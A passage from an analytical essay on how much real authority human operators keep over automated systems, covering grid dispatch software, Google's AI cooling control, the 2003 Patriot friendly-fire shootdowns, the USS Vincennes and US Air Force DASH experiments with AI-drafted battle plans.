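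Operators intervene much more by changing the model's inputs. Between 6 and 7 p.m., when solar output falls and demand is high, they raised the demand forecast in the five-minute market by an average of about 430 MW. In the 15-minute market, which plans slightly further ahead, the average was about 1,400 MW. Part of the increase corrects errors in the model, and part creates spare capacity in case the forecast is wrong.

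Operators may block few results because the software is nearly always right, or because they can't find many of its mistakes in the time they have. We can't tell which from the figures, because they include only the bad results that somebody caught. But operators also adjust the forecasts, so they do more than approve whatever appears, and their authority lies mainly in what they feed into the calculation.

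### Google's cooling system, 2016 to 2018

Staff at Google's data centres had less reason than grid operators to refuse software's advice, because poor advice about cooling would usually waste energy rather than black out a city. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes software from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that recommended how to run the pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Neural networks trained on past sensor readings predicted how efficient the building would be. Other networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not breach the operating limits.

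The company said that in a live test the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. It put the reduction in total overhead, the energy that doesn't reach the computers, at 15 per cent. Because that figure applies only to overhead, the saving in the data centre's total energy is smaller. If a data centre used 12 units of energy on overhead for every 100 on computing, a 15 per cent cut in overhead would save 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6 per cent of the total.

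At this stage staff vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, said the idea for direct control came from the operators. The operators had learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

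Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors, chose the actions it predicted would use the least energy, and sent them to the data centre. Google listed eight safeguards. The software discarded any action in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The data centre's own control system then checked them again. Google monitored the system continuously, kept it in constant contact with the equipment, and had it switch to a neutral state if it breached a limit. Conventional rules served as a backup, with a smooth handover to prevent sudden changes. Staff could override any action or leave AI control at any time.

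Google said the improvement in cooling efficiency under direct control grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. This doesn't mean direct control worked worse than the advice had in 2016, because the two announcements used different measures and Google had deliberately confined the new system to a narrower range of settings. Both results come from the company, and the 2018 figure compares the system with the site's past performance, so other changes over those months could account for part of the improvement.

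### The later trials in commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a better test, conducted in two commercial buildings with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. For three months at each site, the researchers alternated daily between their software and Trane's conventional controller. They compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The software saved about 9 per cent of the cooling plant's energy at a university campus and 13 per cent at a building with shops, flats and a clinic, and kept to the comfort limits about as well as Trane's controller.

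These savings are smaller than Google's but more convincing. Trane's controller had also been tuned beforehand, which made it harder to beat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the trials as evidence for reinforcement learning, in which software improves by learning from the results of its actions, but notes that they were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data-centre system as a confirmed case, because no public primary source establishes that the system used reinforcement learning.

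Once the staff in the trials stopped approving each action, they exercised their authority by setting limits on the software. It had to respect 59 limits on what it could do and 24 on the conditions that resulted. Building managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they found it very hard to list every limit in advance, and had never before had to express them so precisely. Sometimes their limits conflicted and left the software with no permitted action, so the researchers had to work out with them which limits were really necessary.

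A manager who approves actions one by one can rely on knowledge that is hard to put into words. When the software controls the equipment directly, that knowledge affects the outcome only if somebody has already turned it into a limit, or if the manager happens to be watching and steps in. The manager therefore loses authority, even though they can still switch the system off.

### When frequent advice becomes an instruction

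The labels on these systems do not reliably show who is deciding. In its 2016 graph, Google used "ML (machine learning) Control" to mark the periods when staff were following the software's recommendations. Luo and colleagues called their five-minute set points "recommendations", although the building's control system carried them out without anyone accepting them.

Advice can turn into an instruction without anyone changing the rules, partly because checking it takes work. A dispatcher on a 12-hour shift would see 144 dispatch runs. Checking each for two minutes would take 4.8 hours, and at California's rate the dispatcher would find a reason to block a run less than once every two shifts. Checking most runs quickly is reasonable under these conditions, but it is also how automation bias develops. Google's operators had a milder form of the same problem, because the advice was good enough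 that vetting and carrying it out had become a chore.

Refusing also becomes harder as others come to rely on compliance. PJM's program calculates its next set points as if plants will follow the last ones as far as they can, so a dispatcher has to make up for any plant that doesn't. An operator needs a reason to block a run, and may have to defend it, but usually doesn't need one to approve it. Advice in effect becomes an instruction when an employer asks staff to explain their refusals but never their acceptances.

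Frequent advice still makes sense, because people could not recalculate the cheapest safe output of hundreds of power stations every five minutes. Having someone carefully review every set point would mostly waste that person's time. Operators could more usefully focus on the runs where the software is likely to be wrong, such as those with suspect sensor data or a solar farm producing far less than its stated maximum. They also need the time and staff to intervene.

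### AI assistants in grid control rooms

Newer AI tools advise operators on problems that the dispatch program does not solve. The Dutch-German grid operator TenneT has put one called GridOptions into its control room to help relieve overloaded lines. Its users have rated it highly, but high ratings don't show that it improves their decisions. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster object that such tools only offer one-way help, and they want operators and software to exchange information in both directions.

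Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 is at an earlier stage. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on an EU project that ran through this period, describes AI for electricity, railway and air traffic control at three levels of automation, starting with full human control. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) connects language models to grid simulations so engineers can request studies in plain language. It calls for a traceable record of the work and limits on what each user can access, and it treats human oversight as a requirement of the EU's AI Act. It presents the software as a first step and outlines a plan to evaluate it.

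According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), designers increasingly have language models pass the calculations to conventional grid software. One system it reviews, GAIA, is explicitly advisory and leaves final decisions to human dispatchers. That is a sensible starting point, but Google's cooling system was also advisory in 2016. How much work it takes operators to disagree with a system matters more than what its designers call it, and there is little evidence yet from working control rooms on how much work that is.

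The problem is clearest with software that proposes how to reroute power by opening and closing switches. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a project by Britain's grid operator, NESO, concluded that such tools will become an essential part of running the system every day. An accompanying NESO report found that existing tools are still too slow for decisions within the day and that their interfaces are too basic for control rooms. NESO also found that working out the best switching by hand gets more complex once two or three actions are involved, so operators would find the software's advice hardest to check when they need it most. A simulation can confirm that a proposal keeps every line within its limits, but it won't show that the only crew able to operate a switch is busy elsewhere unless someone has entered that information.

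## Patriot missile crews in 2003: friendly aircraft classified as threats

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, soldiers operating the US Army's Patriot air defence system had to act on a computer's classification of whatever was flying towards them, sometimes within a minute. A mistake could kill people whether they fired or not. They shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Between the two incidents, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery because its radar had locked on to his jet.

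### From a radar track to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station with a small crew. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and a computer classifies each one and shows it to the crew as a symbol on a screen. The classification depends on how the object is flying and on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends out a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder should automatically return the right code. Missiles don't reply, so a missing reply counts as evidence that an object is a missile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

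Patriot crews in Iraq were watching for tactical ballistic missiles, which are fairly short-range rockets aimed at targets on the ground, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal and so would be heading for the battery itself.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises it (the crew is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (the crew is "on the loop"). Automatic mode gives the crew few points at which to influence how the computer conducts an engagement, although an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

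The Patriot batteries were under the land commander in Kuwait, but an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence. A battalion headquarters coordinated the individual batteries. The Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

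The computer's classification determined who had the authority to fire as well as what the crew thought it was firing at. Shooting down aircraft was not the crew's job, but if the computer labelled an aircraft an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence without asking anyone.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in British documents, which use Greenwich time), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it launched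 a missile on its own authority, in self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Tornado's descent happened to match the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents by Ding (2024), adds that earlier tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in the crews' training.

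The crew had little other information. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. It also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

The battery's equipment for the encrypted form, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's was not. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground staff had checked the system before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but the codes would not have helped if the power failure had also disabled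 Mode 1.

The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and gave little attention to spotting false alarms.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft returning to Kuwait. The British inquiry found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures. The people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles could reach.

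### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, according to a Central Command statement reported by Fox News, but nobody was hurt. A Patriot crew had shot down a Tornado the day before after mistaking it for this type of missile.

In July 2003, before the official investigations were finished, the magazine Government Executive reported that the crew had left the battery running automatically so they could take cover, and that the battery had misclassified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the screen to question the classification. The article does not explain why the battery did not fire.

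The pilot made the opposite mistake and took the battery for an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board. The public accounts do not record an order to fire or how many seconds he had. He probably had no quick way to ask the battery to identify itself. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the military analyst Benjamin Lambeth on what other aircrews did when a Patriot radar locked on to them. They dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar) and manoeuvred hard. They knew for certain that the classification was wrong, but they had to call a radar control plane to get the battery to break its lock.

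### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, which meant the computer could stay in automatic mode without being able to launch anything. This seems a sensible precaution, but it changed what an order to prepare the launchers would do:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
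|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier after a mission near Karbala. In his last email home, he had said that avoiding American Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

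The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the shootdown. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the other teams more confident that the track was a missile.

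According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired, killing White.

In the Post's slightly different version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a report carried on an unofficial clone of NBC's news site, quotes more of the official summary. If the copy is accurate, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and somebody violated the procedures for doing so. That wording fits Hawley's account better. The report also says, citing White's father, that the missiles reached the aircraft less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. None of these sources says how long the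 headquarters had to decide.

They also disagree about what the batteries had detected. Central Command's summary says the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says the missile track was false and came from electromagnetic interference between radars. The Patriot's interceptor used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Ding offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. When Patriot radars were close together and following the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles.

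If that is what happened, the second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed. In a made-up example, each battery has a one in 100 chance of showing a false missile. If the errors are independent, both batteries will be wrong at once only one time in 10,000, so a second report is strong confirmation. But if one source of interference affects both screens, both may be wrong nearly one time in 100, and the second report adds almost nothing. The headquarters staff knew that the two crews agreed but had no simple way to tell whether their errors would be independent.

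Some operators already had reason for doubt. A CBS report quoted by the AI Incident Database described Patriot crews seeing incoming ballistic missiles that were not there and wondering which were real.

### Supervising software that the crew could not check

The Defense Science Board found three main weaknesses. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Second, the air defence systems did not share information well, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, the way Patriot operated did not suit the war. Its operating protocol was largely automatic and its crews were trained to trust it, which would make sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine engagements of real ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

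A rough calculation shows how much this ratio matters. About 60 Patriot units were deployed. If each had observed every flight once, they would have made

60 × 41,000 = 2,460,000 observations

If the computer had wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile only once in a million observations, it would still have produced two or three false missile labels. There were nine real missiles, so about one missile label in five would have been wrong. This is only an illustration, because no unit saw every flight and some must have seen the same flight many times. Two of the 11 targets that Patriots actually fired at were friendly, which is a similar proportion.

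A needless missile launch, unlike a needless climb in an airliner, can kill a friendly crew, so even a very low rate of false alarms may be too high.

Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that they had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to control each step. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war, and then cut its crews' experience level and training.

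Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has an interest in saying that the accidents were predictable. But others found the same faults. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training for favouring "rote drills" over critical thinking. An Army lessons-learned briefing, described by Government Executive, said that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at following the whole air picture.

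The job is also hard to do well. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to think that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew was "a de facto fully automated system". The official requirement for "positive human control" had little effect because nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

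Automation bias clearly contributed, since the Army had taught crews to trust the computer. But a more sceptical crew in the Tornado case would still have had the same symbol, the same silent transponder and the same missing communications. Scepticism might have led the crew to wait, which would probably have been enough to save the aircraft, but it would not have helped them identify it. Crews can check the computer only if they have some information from another source.

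### The danger of waiting

The missile threat was real. In February 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. According to Ding, the cause was a timing error that made the software less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

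In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The U.S. Army claimed nine interceptions in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), while the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Commanders were worried about chemical warheads, so they wanted to intercept missiles as high as possible. This left crews less time to think, and a crew that waited for certainty could have let a missile through.

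Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Patriots did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were predicted to land. That reason for holding fire would not have applied when a crew believed it was the target.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from the Air Force controlling authority. Hawley says this effectively removed them from combat, because approval could easily come too late to intercept a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

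Hawley accepts that some attacks require nearly autonomous operation, because operators would be overwhelmed if they had to approve each engagement when many ballistic missiles arrived at once. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, and said this would require changes to software, displays and training. Both are possible if crews can match the level of automation to the situation, but automatic mode gave them few levels of control between full automation and manual approval.

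### The USS Vincennes, 1988

An earlier disaster shows that giving people more control is not enough. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter would. The captain decided to fire.

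The Vincennes' crew was under great pressure. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and less than four minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the end of the encounter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Official investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning the crew expected an attack and misread the evidence to fit that expectation.

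Ding puts more weight on the display. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so during a battle an operator had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times. An engineer at RCA, which built the system, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. The crew may also have confused the airliner's distance, which was falling, with its altitude.

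Another possible explanation is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and attached the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received an accurate altitude for the wrong plane. The system held the correct data, but the crew could easily fail to retrieve it, so the usual summary that the machine was right and the people were wrong is a little too simple.

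The Vincennes crew had the control that the Patriot crews lacked, but they needed information they could read correctly in a few seconds, and perhaps a second opinion. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* says that seconds before the Vincennes fired, another American warship, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft not to be hostile.

### Who answered for it, and what changed

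Nobody was publicly punished for any of the shootdowns. Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed its procedures and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command blamed a fault in the aircraft's IFF. The British inquiry also cited that fault, along with the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the battery's isolation. The British had no authority over American software, so their published recommendations dealt mainly with their own transponders and with coordination. The inquiry also recommended that liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

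In the F/A-18 case, Hawley says an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so the reprimand may never have been issued. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

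The Vincennes case ended in much the same way. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators faulted one officer for passing information to the captain without properly checking it. The defence secretary's memorandum, published with Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), withdrew an administrative censure. Ding notes that the 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

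Clearing the Patriot crews was fair because they had done what the Army trained them to do. But the people who wrote the broad criteria for classifying missiles, left known faults in place and shortened the training were much harder to identify, and no public finding held any of them personally accountable.

The Army later added satellite radios at battalion level to give headquarters better contact with the authorities who identify targets and approve engagements. It also improved the software that classifies objects and matches tracks from different sensors, and increased oversight of firing decisions. Instructors began using cases like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question the computer's classification. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning that worked for every type of failure.

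When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to approve any Patriot shot. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. He reported that the same sorts of incident still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

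## US Air Force experiments of 2025 and 2026: software that drafts a battle staff's options

Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that drafts plans for tasks such as striking a target or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. It can produce thousands of plans in an hour, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had a single classification to accept or doubt in about a minute. Officers keep all the formal authority, because one of them has to approve a plan before anyone acts on it. But with thousands to choose from, the software largely determines which plans they see and can therefore approve.

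The Air Force calls the experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasted about two weeks. Companies and the Air Force's own coders wrote software in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, and military crews tested it in simulated battles. No real operation depended on the resulting plans, so nobody had to take responsibility for a bad one.

### From the commander's intent to an order

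A battle management crew directs aircraft and other forces during an operation. It receives tasks, such as destroying a missile launcher, and works out who should do them and with what. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a captain who took part in the second experiment says this is slow because one task may need weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Several tasks also often arrive at once.

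The crew answers with a course of action, a plan option that states which forces do what, when and in what order. In formal planning, the commander first sets out an intent, the result the operation should achieve. The staff then analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, play them out in a wargame and compare them, as the U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* sets out. The commander approves one, and the staff turn it into a plan or order. Sri Lanka Navy doctrine describes a similar process, in which planners check that each option is suitable, feasible, acceptable, complete and distinguishable from the others.

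Crews in the middle of a battle do all this faster and less formally. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes how the Air Force broke command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, to find out where software could help. The 2025 experiments covered three decisions that crews make in sequence. A crew that detects an enemy radar first decides what to do about it, for example destroy it, jam it or leave it alone. It then picks the best means, perhaps a missile from a particular bomber. Finally, it adds whatever else the bomber needs, such as refuelling and escorts, and the result is a course of action.

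### The three experiments of 2025

In April 2025, DASH 1 tested software for the first of these decisions. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario without it, then through similar scenarios with tools the developers had just built. According to SIGNAL Media's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*, their average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had managed alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors comparable to theirs.

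The order of the runs favoured the software, because the crews used it after practising on a similar problem. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the scenarios as "similar but not identical", so one may have been easier. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but this design can't separate the effect of practice from that of the software. Having half the crews use the software first would have helped.

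DASH 2 followed in July. Six companies and one military team wrote software to match weapons to targets. The crews had to consider Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

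Officials disagreed about how good these solutions were. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said that the software's error rate was similar to people's and that fixing one algorithm would have raised the valid share of one company's recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that catching a subtle error like this takes more expertise than catching an absurd one.

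Both officers could be right. People also make many mistakes, but software that produces 30 times as many options at the same error rate produces 30 times as many bad ones. If 70 per cent of 6,000 options were valid, the other 1,800 would be invalid.

The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Ohlund said the software was 16 times faster. Claude said it produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. By Claude's figures, the software finished its set about 120 times faster and was about 400 times faster per plan. The two men may have been describing different tasks or averages, but neither explained the difference. The software was clearly much faster, but these figures don't establish by how much.

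DASH 3, in September 2025, covered the third decision, and British battle managers joined the Americans and Canadians. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that the software generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97 per cent of those from the best system were "viable and tactically valid". It reported that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

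### What the 97 per cent measured

Seven development teams took part in DASH 3, and the 97 per cent is the best team's score. The best score in a group tends to exaggerate how good the winner is. Suppose all seven tools got 85 per cent of plans right in the long run, and the judges scored 30 plans from each. Through luck alone, the top tool would score about 93 per cent on average. The Air Force's account omits the other tools' scores and the number of plans behind each percentage, so readers can't tell how much of the 97 per cent was luck.

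The winning company had also prepared its data unusually well. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that it had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings before its software worked on the problems. The human crews had to work from about 20 pages of documents, whose contents they often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company's preparation was legitimate engineering, and an army could do the same before a war, but the comparison would have been more informative if some of the crews had also received the cleaned-up tables.

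The participants were also working outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, electronic warfare and other unfamiliar areas, and they had an hour to solve them. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also used unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data. Ohlund's team deliberately made the test stressful, and a real war would surely bring unfamiliar problems too. The 48 per cent is therefore a fair warning about how crews might cope with such problems, but it doesn't measure how well experienced planners do their own jobs.

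The scoring tested whether a plan was feasible, which is only part of what makes a good course of action. War on the Rocks, a defence website, explains "viable and tactically valid" as essentially meaning that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. A plan can pass this test and still require greater sacrifices than the commander will accept, or be almost identical to the one listed above it. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The 97 per cent score is therefore weak evidence that the developers had fixed mistakes like the infrared weapon in the clouds.

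Ohlund acknowledged most of these limits. He said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that they covered only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

### Measuring people and software together

An air force needs to know how good a crew's final choice is when the crew uses the software, and the experiments were partly set up to find out. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, and researchers collected data on workload and teamwork. But most of the published figures describe the software's output or the crews' speed.

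| Experiment | Figures for the software's own output | Figures for people using it |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Three times as many valid solutions; errors similar to people's | Average decision time cut seven-fold |
| DASH 2 | Under ten seconds; 30 times more options; errors similar to people's | None, though crews said they worked faster |
| DASH 3 | Under a minute; 97 per cent valid for the best tool | None |
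| MASH, May 2026 | None | One crew did five or six tasks in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | None | None |

None of these figures shows whether crews made better final decisions. For that, the Air Force would have to report how many bad plans the crews caught and how many good ones they threw out. If 70 per cent of plans are valid and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones without rejecting any good ones, then out of every ten plans:

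7 ÷ (7 + 1.5) ≈ 82 per cent of those that pass are valid

Better software improves the results but makes the reviewer's job duller. When 97 per cent of plans are valid, a reviewer can approve dozens in a row and gets little practice at spotting a bad one. The Air Force could measure how well reviewers catch bad plans by secretly inserting flawed ones and counting how many they approve.

### Ranking as a form of authority

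At DASH 2's rate of production, a single reviewer could not look at everything:

3,600 seconds ÷ 6,000 options = 0.6 seconds each

At 20 problems an hour, a reviewer has three minutes for each problem, which comes with about 300 options. If judging an option takes 30 seconds, the reviewer can judge six of them, or 2 per cent.

In DASH 2, the companies had to give battle managers a ranked list, and Ohlund said the software could order its recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. If a reviewer with three minutes reads from the top, only the first six of 300 options get considered. On the ten-level scale of automation, a ranked list of 300 looks like level 2 (a full range of options), but this reviewer effectively gets level 3 (only a few).

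To rank plans, the software also needs a way to weigh one aim against another. For example, it could score two hypothetical plans for destroying a radar by taking each plan's chance of success and subtracting a penalty for the risk of losing an aircraft.

| Plan | Chance of success | Chance of losing an aircraft | Score if the risk counts once | Score if the risk counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
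| Attack from close range | 90% | 10% | 80 | 70 |
| Fire a missile from a distance | 80% | 4% | 76 | 72 |

Counting the risk twice reverses the order. A commander who asks for the radar to be destroyed without unnecessary losses hasn't said which score to use, so whoever sets the penalty interprets that intent. The commander can still pick the second plan, but in a list of 300, many others may be ranked between the two. War on the Rocks argues that commanders should decide how much risk to accept. Whoever sets the penalty has already made a provisional decision about risk, which a busy commander may never notice.

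Ranking can also push the worst mistakes to the top. Software that ignores cloud cover will overrate infrared weapons on a cloudy day, so plans that use them will rank too high. The 6,000 options may then be more valid on average than the six that somebody reads. Good rankings have the opposite effect. Since the top few plans can be better or worse than average, testers need to score them separately.

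A participant told DefenseScoop that the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and that this made battle managers more confident. But reasons for the first choice do not show what is missing from the top of the list. A crew would probably do better with five plans that differ in important ways, and a way to change the penalty for risk and see how the ranking changes.

The software's suggestions are hardest to check where they add most to what the operator already knows. One sergeant said DASH 2 had made him think of satellites for a job he would normally give to a reconnaissance aircraft, but he also said he wasn't trained to make full use of other services' equipment. Someone in his position can get useful ideas from the software's list and still be unable to recognise a bad suggestion. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke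 Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle management programmes, suggests keeping early uses narrow because people then still have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like. That is sensible, but it gives up some of the benefit of searching across every service's weapons.

The Air Force's vocabulary can make it hard to see how much authority has moved to software. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says a person in the loop helps create the decision, while a person on the loop makes "some final decisions" after the computer has done the recommending, prioritising and sequencing. Ohlund's version of "on the loop" still requires a person's approval, unlike the usual military sense, so it is safer than readers might assume from the name. But someone who only makes the last choice from a list software has sorted has less influence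 than they might expect of a "final decision-maker".

### The 2026 experiments and the limits of the crew's authority

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in a larger experiment called MASH, which adds "Multi" to the front of the DASH name. Space Force members worked in the crews for the first time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* explains that each simulation linked three tools from different teams, using Air Force Research Laboratory software to pass data between the tools.

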